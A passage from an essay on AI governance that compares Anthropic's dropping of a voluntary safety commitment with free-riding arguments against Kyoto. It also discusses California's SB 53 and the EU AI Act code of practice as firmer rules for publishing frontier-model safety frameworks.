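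When Anthropic gave up a commitment it had made voluntarily, it used the same argument the US Senate had used against Kyoto. Free-riding seems to explain the decision better than manufactured doubt, because Anthropic did not claim that the danger had shrunk. Anthropic may also be right that a pause by one careful company would mainly help less careful ones.

The duty to publish a framework became firmer over the same period. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of complying with its AI Act, commit to a similar framework, and the Act allows much larger fines. Mistral had published no framework under the Seoul commitments, but it signed the code.

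These laws go further than the Paris Agreement in one respect, because a country that misses its own target under Paris has broken no rule. But a Californian developer can still rewrite a framework it no longer wants to follow, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
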